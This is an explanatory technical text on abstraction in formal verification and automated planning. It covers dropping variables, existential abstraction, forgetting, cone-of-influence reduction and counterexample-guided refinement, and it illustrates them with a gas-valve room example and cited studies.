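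| save | From (0, g) to (0, g) | The same |
| start | From (v, g) to (v, g) | The same |

In version A, "open" is available with the fan on or off. From (0, 0), it leads to (1, 0) if the fan is on and to (1, 1), where there is gas, if the fan is off. Safety can't be proved in this abstract model, which is correct because version A is unsafe. The shortest abstract path to gas is "open" alone, but in the concrete model the fan is running at the start, so opening the valve immediately does no harm. The longer path "save", "open" does lead to gas in the concrete model. An engineer who checked only the shortest path could wrongly conclude that the alarm was false.

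In version B, "open" has no concrete step when f is false, so (0, 0) leads only to (1, 0). From there, "shut" leads back to (0, 0) and "start" changes nothing. The reachable abstract states are therefore (0, 0) and (1, 0), and neither has gas. This proves version B safe with two reachable states instead of three, and without the fan in the abstract model. The interlock still affects the result because the computation applies it before dropping f.

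The result depends on whether f is removed before or after the parts of an action's description are combined. In version B, the description of "open" is a conjunction of a precondition, "f is true", and some effects, including "g becomes true if f is false". Suppose we save effort by removing f from each part separately. Some value of f satisfies the precondition, so the precondition disappears. Some value of f also lets gas in, so the effects again allow both (1, 0) and (1, 1). Together, the simplified parts produce a false alarm, because the precondition requires f to be true and gas enters only if f is false.

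Clarke and colleagues prove that working part by part never loses a step but can add steps wherever the description joins parts with "and". Joining parts with "or" adds no steps, so it is safe to treat the four actions one at a time. They accept the loss of precision because the exact computation starts from the full concrete model and was often impossible even when they could represent that model. Their compiler instead works from the program text, abstracting each basic operation and then combining the results. This gives the same model as the exact computation if every basic operation is compatible with the merging, as addition and multiplication are when numbers with the same remainder are merged. Similarly, the simplest way to remove a variable from a planner's action description is not always sound.

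### Dropped variables as free inputs

Hardware engineers have another way of dropping a variable. A circuit stores its state in registers, and logic gates compute each register's next value from the current registers and the inputs. To drop a register, the engineer disconnects it from the gates that feed it and treats its output as a free input, which can take any value at every step. The engineer can also remove the gates that served only to compute its next value. Robert Kurshan introduced this method, called localization reduction. Barner, Geist and Gringauze describe it in *Symbolic Localization Reduction with Reconstruction Layering and Backtracking* as a completely automatic scheme that alternates abstraction with refinement, although it can still require a lot of computing resources.

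For a circuit like this, localization and the formula for R′ give the same abstract steps. From any state, the dropped register has some next value, so the quantifier over z′ imposes no restriction. The quantifier over z allows any current value, as a free input does.

The fan can become a free input in the same way. At each step someone picks a value for f, and both the precondition of "open" and its conditional effect use that value. In version B, picking "off" makes "open" unavailable and picking "on" keeps the gas out, so the proof succeeds. The part-by-part computation is equivalent to picking a value of f separately for the precondition and the effect.

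Localization removes registers but adds inputs. Baumgartner and Mony point out in *Maximal Input Reduction of Sequential Netlists via Synergistic Reparameterization and Localization Strategies* that automatic verification generally needs resources that grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They therefore look for a cut through the circuit that adds as few inputs as possible while still producing an over-approximation.

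### Forgetting a proposition

Logicians know the same operation as forgetting. To forget a proposition p in a formula T, one writes T once with p replaced by "true" and once with p replaced by "false", and joins the two with "or":

forget(T, p) = T[p/true] ∨ T[p/false].

Eiter and Kern-Isberner's *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective* traces this definition to George Boole in 1854. Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter made forgetting a topic in artificial intelligence in 1994. In one of the survey's examples, a knowledge base about dinner contains three rules: there is red or white wine, fish requires white, and beef requires red. Setting "fish" to true gives a formula that requires white wine. Setting it to false leaves only the rules that there is red or white wine and that beef requires red. The first formula is stricter, so joining the two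 with "or" gives the second.

Steps can also be written as formulas. In version B, the formula for "open" requires that f is true, v′ is true, f′ equals f, and g′ is true exactly when g is true or f is false. If f is false, the first condition fails, so this case drops out. If f is true, the formula reduces to "v′ and f′ are true and g′ equals g". Forgetting f′ as well leaves "v′ is true and g′ equals g", which describes exactly the steps in the table. Both f and f′ have to be forgotten because the formula includes the fan's state before and after the step.

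This agreement holds in general. A model of a formula is an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true. Eiter and Kern-Isberner show that forgetting p leaves exactly the old models with their value for p removed. If the formula describes steps, each model is a pair of states joined by a step, so forgetting the dropped variables gives exactly the steps of the existential abstraction.

"Forgetting" has a second meaning, and confusing the two would be unsafe. Eiter and Kern-Isberner distinguish forgetting about white wine from giving up the belief that white wine goes well with fish. Giving up the belief keeps the vocabulary but makes a formula no longer derivable. They also use "abstraction" only for changes of vocabulary, such as merging red and white wine into "wine", whereas existential abstraction covers both merging values and dropping variables.

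Eiter and Kern-Isberner discuss James Delgrande's proposal that forgetting should lose the ability to express some information but not the information itself. Forgetting f in the formula for a single step fits this description, because the resulting formula still implies everything the original did about v and g. But a path is a conjunction of steps, and the value of f after one step must equal its value before the next. The abstract model forgets f separately in the initial condition and in each step, so it loses those connections, for the same reason that handling "open" part by part lost the interlock.

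Suppose we remove the action "save" from version A, so that the fan runs forever and the room is safe. The abstract model can still reach (1, 1), because it doesn't record that the fan started on and its formula for "open" includes the case where the fan is off. Writing out a whole path and only then forgetting f would avoid this false alarm, but the formula grows with every step. It takes less computation here to prove separately that the fan is always on, add that fact to the formula for each step, and then forget f. "Open" then leads from (0, 0) only to (1, 0), and the proof succeeds without the fan.

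## When a variable can be deleted and when its effects must be left open

Planners and model checkers both drop variables. ALPINE deletes them from the text of a planning model. Clarke's *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* describes localization reduction, which keeps the components closest to the specification in a graph of variable dependencies. Every other variable gets a nondeterministic assignment, meaning that several outcomes are possible and the model gives no probability to any of them.

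A safety proof can remain valid after a variable is dropped from the model, but it becomes unreliable if the simplified model also rules out something the variable could have caused.

### Three ways to drop the fan

In version A of the gas-valve room, which has no interlock, "open" opens the valve and also lets gas in if the fan is off. Suppose an engineer again drops the fan variable f, which leaves abstract states (v, g). The actions "save" and "start" change only the fan, so they no longer do anything. The abstract model has no fan, so "open" can't keep the condition "if the fan is off". The engineer can delete the whole conditional effect, delete only its condition, or allow both outcomes.

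The table shows how each choice affects two claims, both false in version A. The claim that there is never gas fails after "save" and "open". The claim that there is gas whenever the valve is open fails after "open" alone, because the fan is running at the start.

| Change to "open" | Steps of "open" from (0, 0) | Reachable states | "There is never gas" | "Whenever the valve is open, there is gas" |
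|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the conditional effect | To (1, 0) | (0, 0), (1, 0) | Proved, but false | Not proved |
| Delete only the condition | To (1, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | Not proved | Proved, but false |
| Allow both outcomes | To (1, 0) and (1, 1) | All four | Not proved | Not proved |

Deleting the conditional effect gives the same abstract model as assuming that the fan always runs. That model omits the step that fills the room with gas, so the proof of safety is false.

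Deleting only the condition amounts to assuming the worst case for gas, which is that the fan is always off. The model still raises an alarm about gas, but it loses the step in which someone opens the valve and no gas builds up, so it "proves" that an open valve always means gas. A technician who trusted this claim would take a gas reading of zero as evidence that the valve is shut. The missing step can also hide a different danger. If the room had a burner that nobody can light while there is gas, the abstract model would show that nobody can ever light it with the valve open, although in version A they can. Assuming the worst about a dropped variable is safe only if it is the worst case for every claim proved on the model.

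Allowing both outcomes combines the steps for a running fan with the steps for a stopped one. The result is the existential abstraction of version A computed earlier, so any safety property of v and g that holds in the abstraction also holds in version A.

### Rewriting the text of a planning model

An engineer usually has to make such changes in the text of a model, because the full transition system is too large to write out. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, give two rules for doing this in planning languages similar to STRIPS. They start from a deterministic model, in which each action leads from any given state to exactly one next state. To drop a predicate p, such as "the gripper is holding the block", they change each action as follows:

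- If p occurs in the action's precondition or in the condition of an effect, that effect becomes "happens or not".
- If p occurs in the effect itself, the part about p is deleted and the rest stays.

The first rule leaves open everything that p could influence. The second covers changes to p, which the abstract model cannot record. Srivastava and colleagues state the guarantee as a(γ(s)) ⊆ γ([a(s)]), where γ gives the concrete states that an abstract state stands for. If the concrete action a leads from a state that s stands for to a state t, then some outcome of the abstract action stands for t. A safety proof needs this over-approximation.

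For version A, the rules give the last row of the table: "open" always opens the valve, and gas enters or doesn't. The rules are less precise for version B, which has the interlock. There the precondition of "open" mentions the fan, so each of the action's two effects separately becomes "happens or not". From (0, 0), "open" can now lead to any of the four abstract states, including (0, 1), where the room has gas although the valve is still shut, an outcome no concrete state allows. The proof therefore fails, although version B is safe and its exact existential abstraction is enough to show it. Removing f from each part of the description separately caused the same loss of precision.

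Leaving effects open can also make a model useless in practice. In an earlier version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues describe a robot that has to empty a dishwasher. The abstract model records roughly where each dish is, but not the dishes' exact shapes or the path of the robot's arm. Since those details determine whether the arm hits something, a model that allowed for every possible result would have to include, for each arm movement, every way broken dishes could end up scattered around the kitchen. Working out which of these results are possible would require reasoning with the detailed model that the engineer wanted to avoid. A verifier can skip that work by allowing impossible results too, but then it probably can't prove much about the dishes.

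### When the abstract model stays deterministic

The abstract model loses precision partly because its states don't record which actions led to them. In version A, doing "start" and then "open" never lets gas in, because the fan is running by the time the valve opens. In the abstract model, "start" does nothing and "open" may let gas in, so the same two actions can have an outcome that is impossible in the concrete model.

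Srivastava and colleagues call an abstraction Markovian if this never happens. Write [a](s) for the abstract states that the action a can lead to from the concrete states behind s. The abstraction is Markovian if, for every sequence of actions and every abstract state s,

[a₁ … aₖ](s) = [a₁] … [aₖ](s).

The left side is the result of carrying out the whole sequence in the concrete model and abstracting only at the end. The right side is the result of applying the abstract actions one at a time. The right side always includes the left, so an abstraction that isn't Markovian can cause false alarms but not false proofs.

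They also prove that an abstraction fails to be Markovian exactly when some sequence of actions can force the system into concrete states that lack one of the abstract steps. This happens in the room. The abstract state (0, 0) stands for two concrete states, one with the fan on and one with it off, and only the state with the fan off gives rise to the abstract step from (0, 0) to (1, 1). But "start" takes both concrete states to the one with the fan on, from which "open" can't produce gas.

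This cannot happen if the abstraction keeps every predicate that any precondition in the model's text uses. The abstract model is then deterministic and the abstraction is Markovian. All the concrete states behind an abstract state s agree on the kept predicates, so they satisfy the same preconditions. An action therefore makes the same changes to each of them, and they still agree on the kept predicates afterward. The action has only one abstract result from s, and every concrete state behind s leads to it.

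Here, "precondition" must include the conditions of conditional effects. In version A, the fan appears in no action's precondition, but it does appear in the condition of an effect of "open", so dropping the fan gives "open" two possible outcomes.

Unlike the fan, gas (g) does not appear in any precondition or condition in either version of the room. Deleting g and its effects therefore leaves a deterministic and exact model of v and f. That model is enough to check the claim that the valve is never open while the fan is off, which is true in version B and false in version A.

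### When plain deletion is sound

Srivastava and colleagues' test for deleting a variable is stricter than a safety proof needs. Suppose the room also has a lamp, and an action "press" that lights the lamp if the power is on. The power appears in a condition, so under their test it would have to stay. But if the power affects only the lamp, and the lamp affects nothing else, deleting both changes nothing about the valve, the fan or the gas.

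Model checkers find such variables by computing the cone of influence. It starts with the variables that the specification mentions, adds every variable that these depend on, then every variable that those depend on, and so on until nothing new appears. All other variables can go. Kofroň, in *Abstractions and Symmetries*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a circuit with three yes/no variables:

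v₁′ = ¬v₁

v₂′ = v₁ ⊕ v₂

v₃′ = (v₁ ∧ v₂) ⊕ v₃

The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". The circuit is a counter that goes up by one at each step. For a claim about v₁ alone, the cone contains only v₁, and the reduced model has two states. For a claim about v₂, the cone also contains v₁, which gives four states. For a claim about v₃, the cone contains all three variables, so none can be deleted.

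The reduction is exact. The next value of each variable in the cone depends only on the current values of variables in the cone, so the original and reduced circuits are bisimilar. A claim in CTL, a fragment of CTL\*, therefore holds in one circuit if and only if it holds in the other.

In a planning model, a variable depends on every variable in the preconditions of the actions that change it and in the conditions of the effects that change it. In version A, gas depends on the fan, and the fan depends on the valve because "save" requires the valve to be shut. The cone for "there is never gas" is therefore the whole model, so the method can't remove the fan. For a claim about the valve alone, the cone in version A contains only the valve. In version B it also contains the fan, because the interlock makes the valve depend on the fan.

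In *Model Checking Complete Requirements Specifications Using Abstraction*, Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer (1999) derive reduced models automatically from a software specification and the property to be checked. One example is a system that injects coolant into a nuclear reactor when the water pressure is too low. An operator can override the system with a switch called Block and cancel the override with another called Reset. One property says that if Reset is on and the pressure isn't high, the system is not overridden. The property depends on both switches and the pressure, but not on whether the system is injecting coolant, so the variable for coolant injection can be deleted.

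They automated the step because engineers routinely simplify models by hand, using informal arguments, and often make mistakes. They cite work by David Dill and colleagues on the errors that the model checker Murphi reported. Very few were real errors in the design, and many were mistakes people had made in translating the design into a model.

The cone is often too large to help, because it keeps a variable if the property could depend on it in any situation. Telbisz, Bajczi and colleagues note that in concurrent software, where several threads run at once, the result of a statement is often used under one ordering of the threads and unused under another. An analysis of the program text has to keep the variable holding that result for both orderings.

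As with ALPINE's deletions, plain deletion is also sound if the dropped variable influences the others only by blocking whole actions. Suppose a truck needs a full tank to drive to a shop. Without the tank, the model always allows the trip, but it also allows the truck to stay where it is, because any available action may come next and none is required. A conditional effect is different because the rest of the action happens either way. The person who opens the valve doesn't choose whether gas enters, so the model has to include both outcomes explicitly.

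### Proving that no plan exists

Planning researchers have used this kind of deletion to prove that some problems have no solution. Projecting a problem onto a set of variables deletes all other variables wherever they appear, as ALPINE does. In a language as simple as STRIPS, a problem is unsolvable if any of its projections is unsolvable. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg, 2013) uses this fact to detect unsolvable problems automatically. Such proofs are useful in computer security, for example, where a tester can count a system as safe if there is no plan for breaking into it.

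The program tries every set of one variable, then every set of two, and so on up to a limit k. For each set, it searches the projection onto those variables for a path to the goal. If any projection has no path, the original problem has no solution. If every projection has a path, the search doesn't determine whether the original problem has a solution.

In one test problem, a truck has to carry two packages along a one-way road. It has room for only one package and can't come back for the other, so the task is impossible. An unrelated second truck with eight packages of its own makes the problem much larger. The program needed only 4 of the 14 variables to show that there was no solution, and took about a tenth of a second. None of the standard planners tested could show this within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

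The comparison covered six unsolvable problems:

| Method | Problems shown to be unsolvable |
|---|---|
| Checking small projections | 6 of 6 |
| hᵐ, a family of methods that estimate the distance to the goal | 4 of 6 |
| iPDB, which picks fewer but larger projections | 3 of 6 |
| Standard planners | 1 of 6 at most |

The new program took just under five minutes on its slowest proof and never needed a set of more than seven variables. iPDB was much faster on the three problems it could handle. Bäckström and colleagues, who designed some of the six problems themselves, acknowledge that the sample is small and probably biased.

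They also describe a problem on which the method fails completely. It has n yes/no variables arranged in a circle, all initially false. Each variable has one action, which requires that variable to be true and makes the next one true. The goal is to make some variable true. No action is ever available, so there is no solution. But dropping any variable removes the only precondition of the action that required it, and that action can then start the chain. Every projection onto fewer than n variables therefore has a solution, and only the full model shows that the problem has none.

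Dropped variables can cause subtler false alarms too. In the truck problem, each package has a variable for its location, and another variable records whether the truck is full. If a projection keeps the truck's variable but drops a package's location, unloading that package still marks the truck as empty. The model can then unload a package that isn't in the truck, which gives the truck unlimited room. Adding information about which facts can never hold together can prevent some of these false alarms, as it does with spurious states in the blocks world. In one family of blocks problems, the program handled 64 blocks in about five minutes with this information and ran out of memory at 8 without it.

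### Missing effects mean "no change"

Deleting an effect has opposite consequences in a formula and in a planning model. In version A, the formula for "open" requires g′ to be true exactly when g is true or f is false. If an engineer deletes this requirement, g′ can take either value, so gas may appear or disappear, and every concrete step is still allowed. If the engineer deletes the matching line, "if the fan is off, g becomes true", from the planning model, "open" never changes g, because planning languages assume that a variable keeps its value unless an action changes it.

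The specification language that Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer use has the same default, and their reactor example shows how dangerous that default could be. When the pressure is too low, the system injects coolant unless the variable Overridden is true. Overridden becomes true if an operator turns Block on while Reset is off and the pressure is either too low or in the permitted range. Other rules make it false again, and if no rule applies, it keeps its value.

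Suppose an engineer drops Reset by deleting every rule that mentions it. No remaining rule can make Overridden true, so if it starts out false, it stays false. The engineer can then prove that the reduced model injects coolant whenever the pressure is too low. This property fails in the full specification, where an operator can turn Reset off and then turn Block on while the pressure is too low, and the system stops injecting. A sound reduction would keep the rule that makes Overridden true and let Overridden either become true or stay false when someone turns Block on at those pressures.

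### Derived facts and negation

In some planning models, actions directly change only the basic variables. Rules called axioms then determine other facts from these in every state. A derived fact is false unless some axiom makes it true, a convention known as negation as failure. This second default can also turn a deletion into a false claim.

The room can use a derived fact in at least two ways. The model could say that the room is ventilated if the fan is on, and that opening the valve lets gas in if the room is not ventilated. Or it could say that the room is stuffy if the fan is off, and that opening the valve lets gas in if the room is stuffy. The two describe the same room, but dropping the fan affects them differently:

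| Derived fact | Delete the axiom | Delete only the condition about the fan |
|---|---|---|
| "Ventilated" if the fan is on | Never ventilated, so gas always enters | Always ventilated, so gas never enters |
| "Stuffy" if the fan is off | Never stuffy, so gas never enters | Always stuffy, so gas always enters |

Each way of deleting a variable gives a false proof of safety for one of the two wordings, so an engineer can't avoid false proofs by always deleting the same way.

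Negation can also undo the guarantee that deleting a precondition, as ABSTRIPS does, only adds steps. Ivankovic and Haslum, in *Optimal Planning with Axioms*, discuss safety checks on two car control systems, a door lock and an adaptive cruise control. The controller reacts faster than its surroundings change, so the model uses a derived fact to let the environment act only when no control action is available. If an engineer deletes part of a control action's precondition, that action becomes available in more states, so the environment can act in fewer. The abstract model may then omit the sequence of events that leads to a violation.

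Giving up derived facts would avoid the problem, but it would make planning much harder. With axioms, a plain search solved every problem about the cruise control, the hardest in less than a minute. When the same problems were written without axioms, the planners solved none of them, even with up to four hours and 60 GB of memory.

Ivankovic and Haslum keep the axioms and let each dropped basic variable take any of its values. They treat a condition on derived facts as false only if they can prove that no combination of those values makes it true. In their example, two roadblocks, A and B, can move along the roads of a small network, and the goal is to isolate node 6, which means making it unreachable from node 1. The projection keeps A's position and drops B's. When A is on the road between nodes 1 and 5, node 6 is reachable wherever B is, so the abstract model can safely treat the goal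 as unmet. Deleting B would be unsound, because some positions of A isolate node 6 only in combination with B. For a conditional effect like the one in the room, a verifier would have to check both whether the condition can hold and whether it can fail, and allow both outcomes if both are possible.

These checks require a logic solver and are often too slow to be worthwhile. A faster method gives each condition one of three values: true, false or unknown. A condition about a basic variable is unknown when that variable has several possible values, and the method treats unknown conditions as ones that may hold. This is still sound but less precise. Suppose A can be on any of three roads while B stays on a road where it can't help. Node 6 is reachable in all three cases, but the three-valued method checks each road separately and can't rule out that the node is isolated. The solver gave more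 accurate estimates than the three-valued method in only two of the five groups of test problems. Petit (2026) compares further methods of this kind and conjectures that one of them always gives the same estimates as the three-valued one.

Saribatur and Eiter (2020), in *Omission-based Abstraction for Answer Set Programs*, give deletion rules for a language in which a whole problem consists of such axioms. A solution, called an answer set, is a set of facts that the rules justify. To omit a fact, they change the program as follows:

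- A rule that uses the omitted fact as a condition becomes a choice. If its other conditions hold, its conclusion may be true or not.
- A rule that concludes the omitted fact disappears.
- A constraint, which forbids some combination of facts, disappears entirely if it mentions the omitted fact.

The first two rules closely match those of Srivastava and colleagues for planning actions. Conditions that begin with "not" are treated like any others. Saribatur and Eiter prove that removing the omitted facts from any answer set of the original program gives an answer set of the abstract program, so if the abstract program has no answer set, neither does the original. For example, if a large network contains three nodes that are all connected to each other, one can omit everything else and still show that the network can't be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ.

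A constraint that mentions a dropped variable has to be deleted entirely, because removing only the variable makes the constraint stricter. In one of the paper's examples, a program has two answer sets, {a, c} and {b, d}. Adding the constraint that b and c are never both true changes nothing, since neither answer set contains both. But omitting b and shortening the constraint to "c is never true" eliminates the answer set {a, c}. The same could happen with the room if an engineer wrote the interlock as a constraint that the valve is never open while the fan is off. Dropping the fan variable would leave "the valve is never open", and the abstract model would then be safe only because it excludes every state where the valve is open.

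### When the claim mentions the variable

Deleting a variable from a claim can make the claim stronger or weaker. In version B, the valve is never open while the fan is off. A state violates this claim if the valve is open and the fan is off. Deleting the fan from this condition leaves "the valve is open", which describes more states, so opening the valve for the first time raises a false alarm.

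If the claim is that there is never gas and the fan never stops, a state is bad when there is gas or the fan is off. After the fan variable is deleted, only states with gas still count as bad. Version B never reaches one, so the proof succeeds even though "save" stops the fan in a single step. Existential abstraction would count every combination of valve and gas as bad, including the initial one, because the fan could be off in any of them. The engineer would see at once that this claim can't be proved without the fan variable.

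This problem is rare in planning because a goal there is usually a list of facts that must all hold. Deleting a fact from the list can only add goal states, so no route to the goal is lost. But a safety specification often lists several things that must never happen, and deleting one of them removes bad states from the check.

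## Adding detail back when the proof fails

When a proof fails on an over-approximation, the model checker returns an abstract path to a bad state. The next step is to check whether the concrete model has a matching path. If it does, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the path is a spurious counterexample, and the point where the concrete model has no matching step usually shows which lost detail mattered.

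In 2000, Clarke and four colleagues automated this cycle and called the method counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. Kurshan's localization reduction had already used spurious counterexamples to decide which variables to restore, but it either restored a variable completely or left it free. CEGAR can restore part of the information, such as whether x is less than y, without recording either value.

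### The loop

The procedure has four steps:

1. Build an existential abstraction with few abstract states.
2. Search it for a path to a bad state. If there is none, report that the system is safe.
3. Replay the path in the concrete model. Begin with the initial concrete states behind the first abstract state. At each step, keep only the concrete states that lie in the next abstract state on the path and that the system can reach in one step from those kept before. If a bad state remains at the end, report a real error.
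4. Otherwise, take the last abstract state in which the replay still had concrete states. Split it so that these are separated from the concrete states that could have continued along the path (or, at the end of the path, from the bad ones). Go back to step 2.

Whether the loop ends with a safety proof or an error, the result holds for the concrete model. The preservation theorem applies to a safety proof because every abstract model in the loop is an over-approximation, and the replay has already confirmed any error. Each round splits at least one abstract state, so the loop must end if there are finitely many concrete states, at worst with the concrete model itself. If there are infinitely many, the loop may never end.

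Clarke and his colleagues prove that their method reaches an answer for every claim in their class whose counterexamples are paths or loops. Loops are the counterexamples to claims that something eventually happens, as with the timer whose abstract count could stay positive forever.

Several splits can remove the same counterexample. The coarsest split would keep the next model smallest, but finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The tool therefore uses a faster method that finds a reasonably good split.

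The first abstraction comes from the conditions in the program text. In one example, x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the program tests only whether x = y, whether x < y and whether y = 2. Two pairs (x, y) go into the same abstract state if they agree on all three tests, which reduces nine pairs to five abstract states. Merging the values of x and y separately could not produce this grouping, because two of the tests compare the variables with each other.

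The largest test was a chip design from Fujitsu with about 350 variables and 10,000 lines of code. Two existing model checkers could not handle it, even though one first removed every variable outside the cone of influence. The new tool abstracted 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle error in the design.

### Refining the room

In version A of the gas-valve room, which has no interlock, dropping the fan variable f left abstract states (v, g) and a spurious one-step path to gas by the action "open". The replay of this path fails at (0, 0), which stands for two concrete states, one with the fan on and one with it off. The replay was in the state with the fan on, but only the state with the fan off has a step to gas, so the split has to separate the two by the value of f.

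An engineer who restores f everywhere gets the full model back. Its shortest error is "save" followed by "open", and this one is real.

Splitting only (0, 0) gives five abstract states instead of eight, but it may take another round. The new model has two error paths of length two, "save, open" and "open, open". The second exists because (1, 0) still stands for two concrete states, and in one of them the fan is off, so a second "open" would let gas in. This path is spurious because the room can never have the valve open, the fan off and no gas. If the checker returns it first, the procedure splits (1, 0) as well, which leaves the real error, "save, open", as the only error path of that length.

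Version B, which has the interlock, shows what can go wrong if the abstract model is coarser than existential abstraction. The rewriting rules of Srivastava and colleagues let "open" lead from (0, 0) to any of the four abstract states, two of which have gas. The replay breaks at (0, 0) again, but now there is nothing to split, because neither concrete state has a step to gas. With the fan on, "open" brings no gas, and with the fan off, the interlock blocks "open". The abstract step exists only because the rules treat each effect of "open" separately.

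The engineer can fix this by computing the abstract steps exactly, which again proves version B safe without the fan. Restoring f also works. The rules then have nothing to rewrite, so the abstract model is version B itself, and the proof succeeds on its three reachable states. Restoring a variable is often easier than computing exact steps, but it can add a variable the proof didn't need.

### Starting with no variables

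Planning researchers adapted the method to search for plans. In *Counterexample-guided Planning*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2005) describe a version for planning models with yes/no variables that begins by keeping none of them. At each round, it projects the model onto the variables it has kept so far, using existential quantification, and looks for an abstract plan a₁, …, aₙ. To replay the plan, it writes one formula:

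I(x₁) ∧ a₁(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ aₙ(xₙ, xₙ₊₁) ∧ G(xₙ₊₁)

Here I describes the initial state, G describes the goal, and each xᵢ is a full copy of the concrete variables at one moment. A SAT solver then searches for truth values that make the formula true. If it finds some, the plan works. If none exist, it returns a proof of that, and the planner adds every variable that appears in the proof. Every failed plan adds at least one variable, so the procedure must end.

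For a safety check, the "goal" is gas in the room. With no variables, the abstract model has a single state, which is both initial and bad, so the first abstract plan is empty. The formula for this plan requires the room to have no gas and to have gas at the same time. The refutation uses only the variable g, so the planner adds g to the abstract model.

In version B, the projection onto g alone is already enough to prove the room safe. "Open" requires the fan to be on, and it never changes g when the fan is on, so the projection has no step from "no gas" to "gas". Its only reachable state is "no gas". The earlier attempt had two reachable states because it dropped only the fan and kept the valve.

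In version A, the projection onto g does have such a step, through "open" with the fan off. The formula for the plan "open" has no solution because the fan is on at the start, so a refutation needs both f and g. With f added, the next abstract plan is "save, open". Its formula has a solution, so the planner has found the real error without tracking the valve.

Chatterjee and colleagues also give a version for games with an opponent and random events. It adds detail only in the abstract states that need it, whereas adding a variable to a projection adds detail everywhere. They contrast this with the usual way of refining planning models, which adds variables because they directly influence ones already kept, even if no plan depends on them.

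### Cartesian abstraction

Restoring a whole variable at least doubles the number of abstract states. Seipp and Helmert (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning*, avoid this by giving each abstract state its own list of possible values for every variable. For example, one abstract state might cover every case where a robot is in room A and a ball is either in room A or in the gripper. Another might cover every case where the ball is in room B, wherever the robot is. Each refinement splits one abstract state into two by dividing the values of one variable between them, so the model grows by one state.

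When the planner replays an abstract plan, it can fail in three ways:

- An action's precondition doesn't hold in the concrete state.
- The action is available but leads to a concrete state outside the next abstract state on the path.
- The plan runs to the end, but the final concrete state doesn't meet the goal.

All three occur in their example, in which a robot has to carry a ball from room A to room B:

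| Abstract states | Shortest abstract plan | What happens in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do nothing | The ball is still in room A, so the goal fails |
| 2 | Drop the ball in B | The robot is in A and isn't holding the ball |
| 3 | Move to B, drop the ball | The robot reaches B without the ball and can't drop it |
| 4 | Move to B, drop the ball | The plan assumed the robot would arrive with the ball, but the ball is in A |
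| 5 | Grab the ball, move to B, drop it | The plan works |

The concrete model has only six states, so the saving is tiny. The proof that each split makes progress is more useful to a verifier. For each kind of failure, Seipp and Helmert show that the abstract state contains at least one concrete state in which the plan would not have failed in that way. The split separates this state from the one the replay reached, so both halves are non-empty. Their argument requires that every abstract step corresponds to at least one concrete step, which the rewriting rules failed to guarantee for version B.

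A planner can stop refining at any time and use the distances in the abstract model to guide an ordinary search. A verifier that stops early gets only a lower bound on the length of any real error. If the shortest abstract error has n steps, no real error has fewer than n, though one with n or more may exist.

Seipp and Helmert tested the method on 1,667 tasks from planning competitions, with 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory for each task and at most 15 minutes for refinement:

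| Source of the distance estimates | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One Cartesian abstraction | 682 |
| A separate abstraction for each goal | 744 |
| Abstractions for goals and for landmarks | 790 |
| Merge-and-shrink, which can merge states in any way | 752 |
| iPDB, which uses a collection of projections | 860 |

A landmark is a fact that every plan must make true at some point. When a planner uses several abstractions, it divides the cost of each action among them and then adds up their estimates, so that the sum never exceeds the true distance.

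The single abstraction did worst of the five. On most tasks, it used the full 15 minutes without finding a plan, so the refinement loop alone would not have solved them. Returns from refinement diminish quickly, since raising the estimated distance by one step may require doubling the number of abstract states. Repeating the same refinement many times didn't help, because the abstractions mostly covered the same parts of the task. Given unlimited time and memory, however, CEGAR always finds a plan or proves that there is none, whereas iPDB's search for good projections can get stuck.

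### Does abstraction make the search faster?

Refinement is only worthwhile if searching a series of abstract models takes less time than searching the concrete one. In *Friends or Foes?* (2006), Hoffmann, Sabharwal and Carmel Domshlak examined whether a planner gains from a good abstraction at all. They expected that it would, because to show that a plan of n steps is the shortest, a planner has to prove that no plan of n − 1 steps exists. Like a safety proof, this shows that something can't happen, and model checkers routinely prove such things on abstract models.

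Their main example was Logistics, a standard problem in which trucks and airplanes deliver packages. A package going from city A to city B never needs to visit any other city, so the planner can treat all locations elsewhere as one. Merging them doesn't create any shorter plans. With C cities, S locations per city and P packages, it shrinks the number of states by a factor of more than ((C − 2) × S)^P.

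The experiments used the abstraction with three planners. SATPLAN encodes the existence of a plan of a given length as a formula and gives it to a SAT solver. IPP uses estimates of the distance to the goal. Mips.BDD searches without such estimates and stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams. The test problems had six packages and between 1 and 14 cities. Adding cities makes a larger share of the facts irrelevant, because most packages never go near most cities.

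Mips.BDD was always much faster with the abstraction. SATPLAN was slower with it when more than 48% of the facts were relevant, and faster only when fewer than 42% were. IPP went from slower to faster between 57% and 48%. In a longer version of the study, Domshlak, Hoffmann and Sabharwal (2009) report that the abstraction made SATPLAN only 2.8 times as fast even with 14 cities, where just 24% of the facts were relevant. In the Logistics problems from the 2000 planning competition, 42% of the facts were relevant on average, and SATPLAN was slightly faster without the abstraction.

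The results for other problems were similar. Abstraction gave SATPLAN a somewhat significant advantage in only two of 17 kinds of competition problem. The comparison was also tilted in favour of abstraction, since it used only the best of three or four abstractions for each problem and left out the time it took to build them.

Part of the explanation is a theorem that abstraction can't improve the best case of informed search, meaning search guided by distance estimates or by the kind of reasoning SAT solvers use. With perfect distance estimates, a planner's search leads straight to the goal, and no abstraction can improve on that. This argument only covers problems that have a solution.

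The theorem for SAT solvers is about resolution, the rule behind most of their proofs. A formula for these solvers is a list of clauses, and a refutation derives a contradiction from them. Suppose the abstraction ignores some clauses. Any refutation of the shorter list also refutes the full list, so the abstract formula's shortest refutation can't be shorter than the original's. Domshlak and colleagues considered 24 combinations of an abstraction method with a way of writing the formula. In 20 of them, the abstract refutation can never be shorter. The other four merge values, as the Logistics abstraction does, and whether the refutation can be shorter there depends on how the formula is written.

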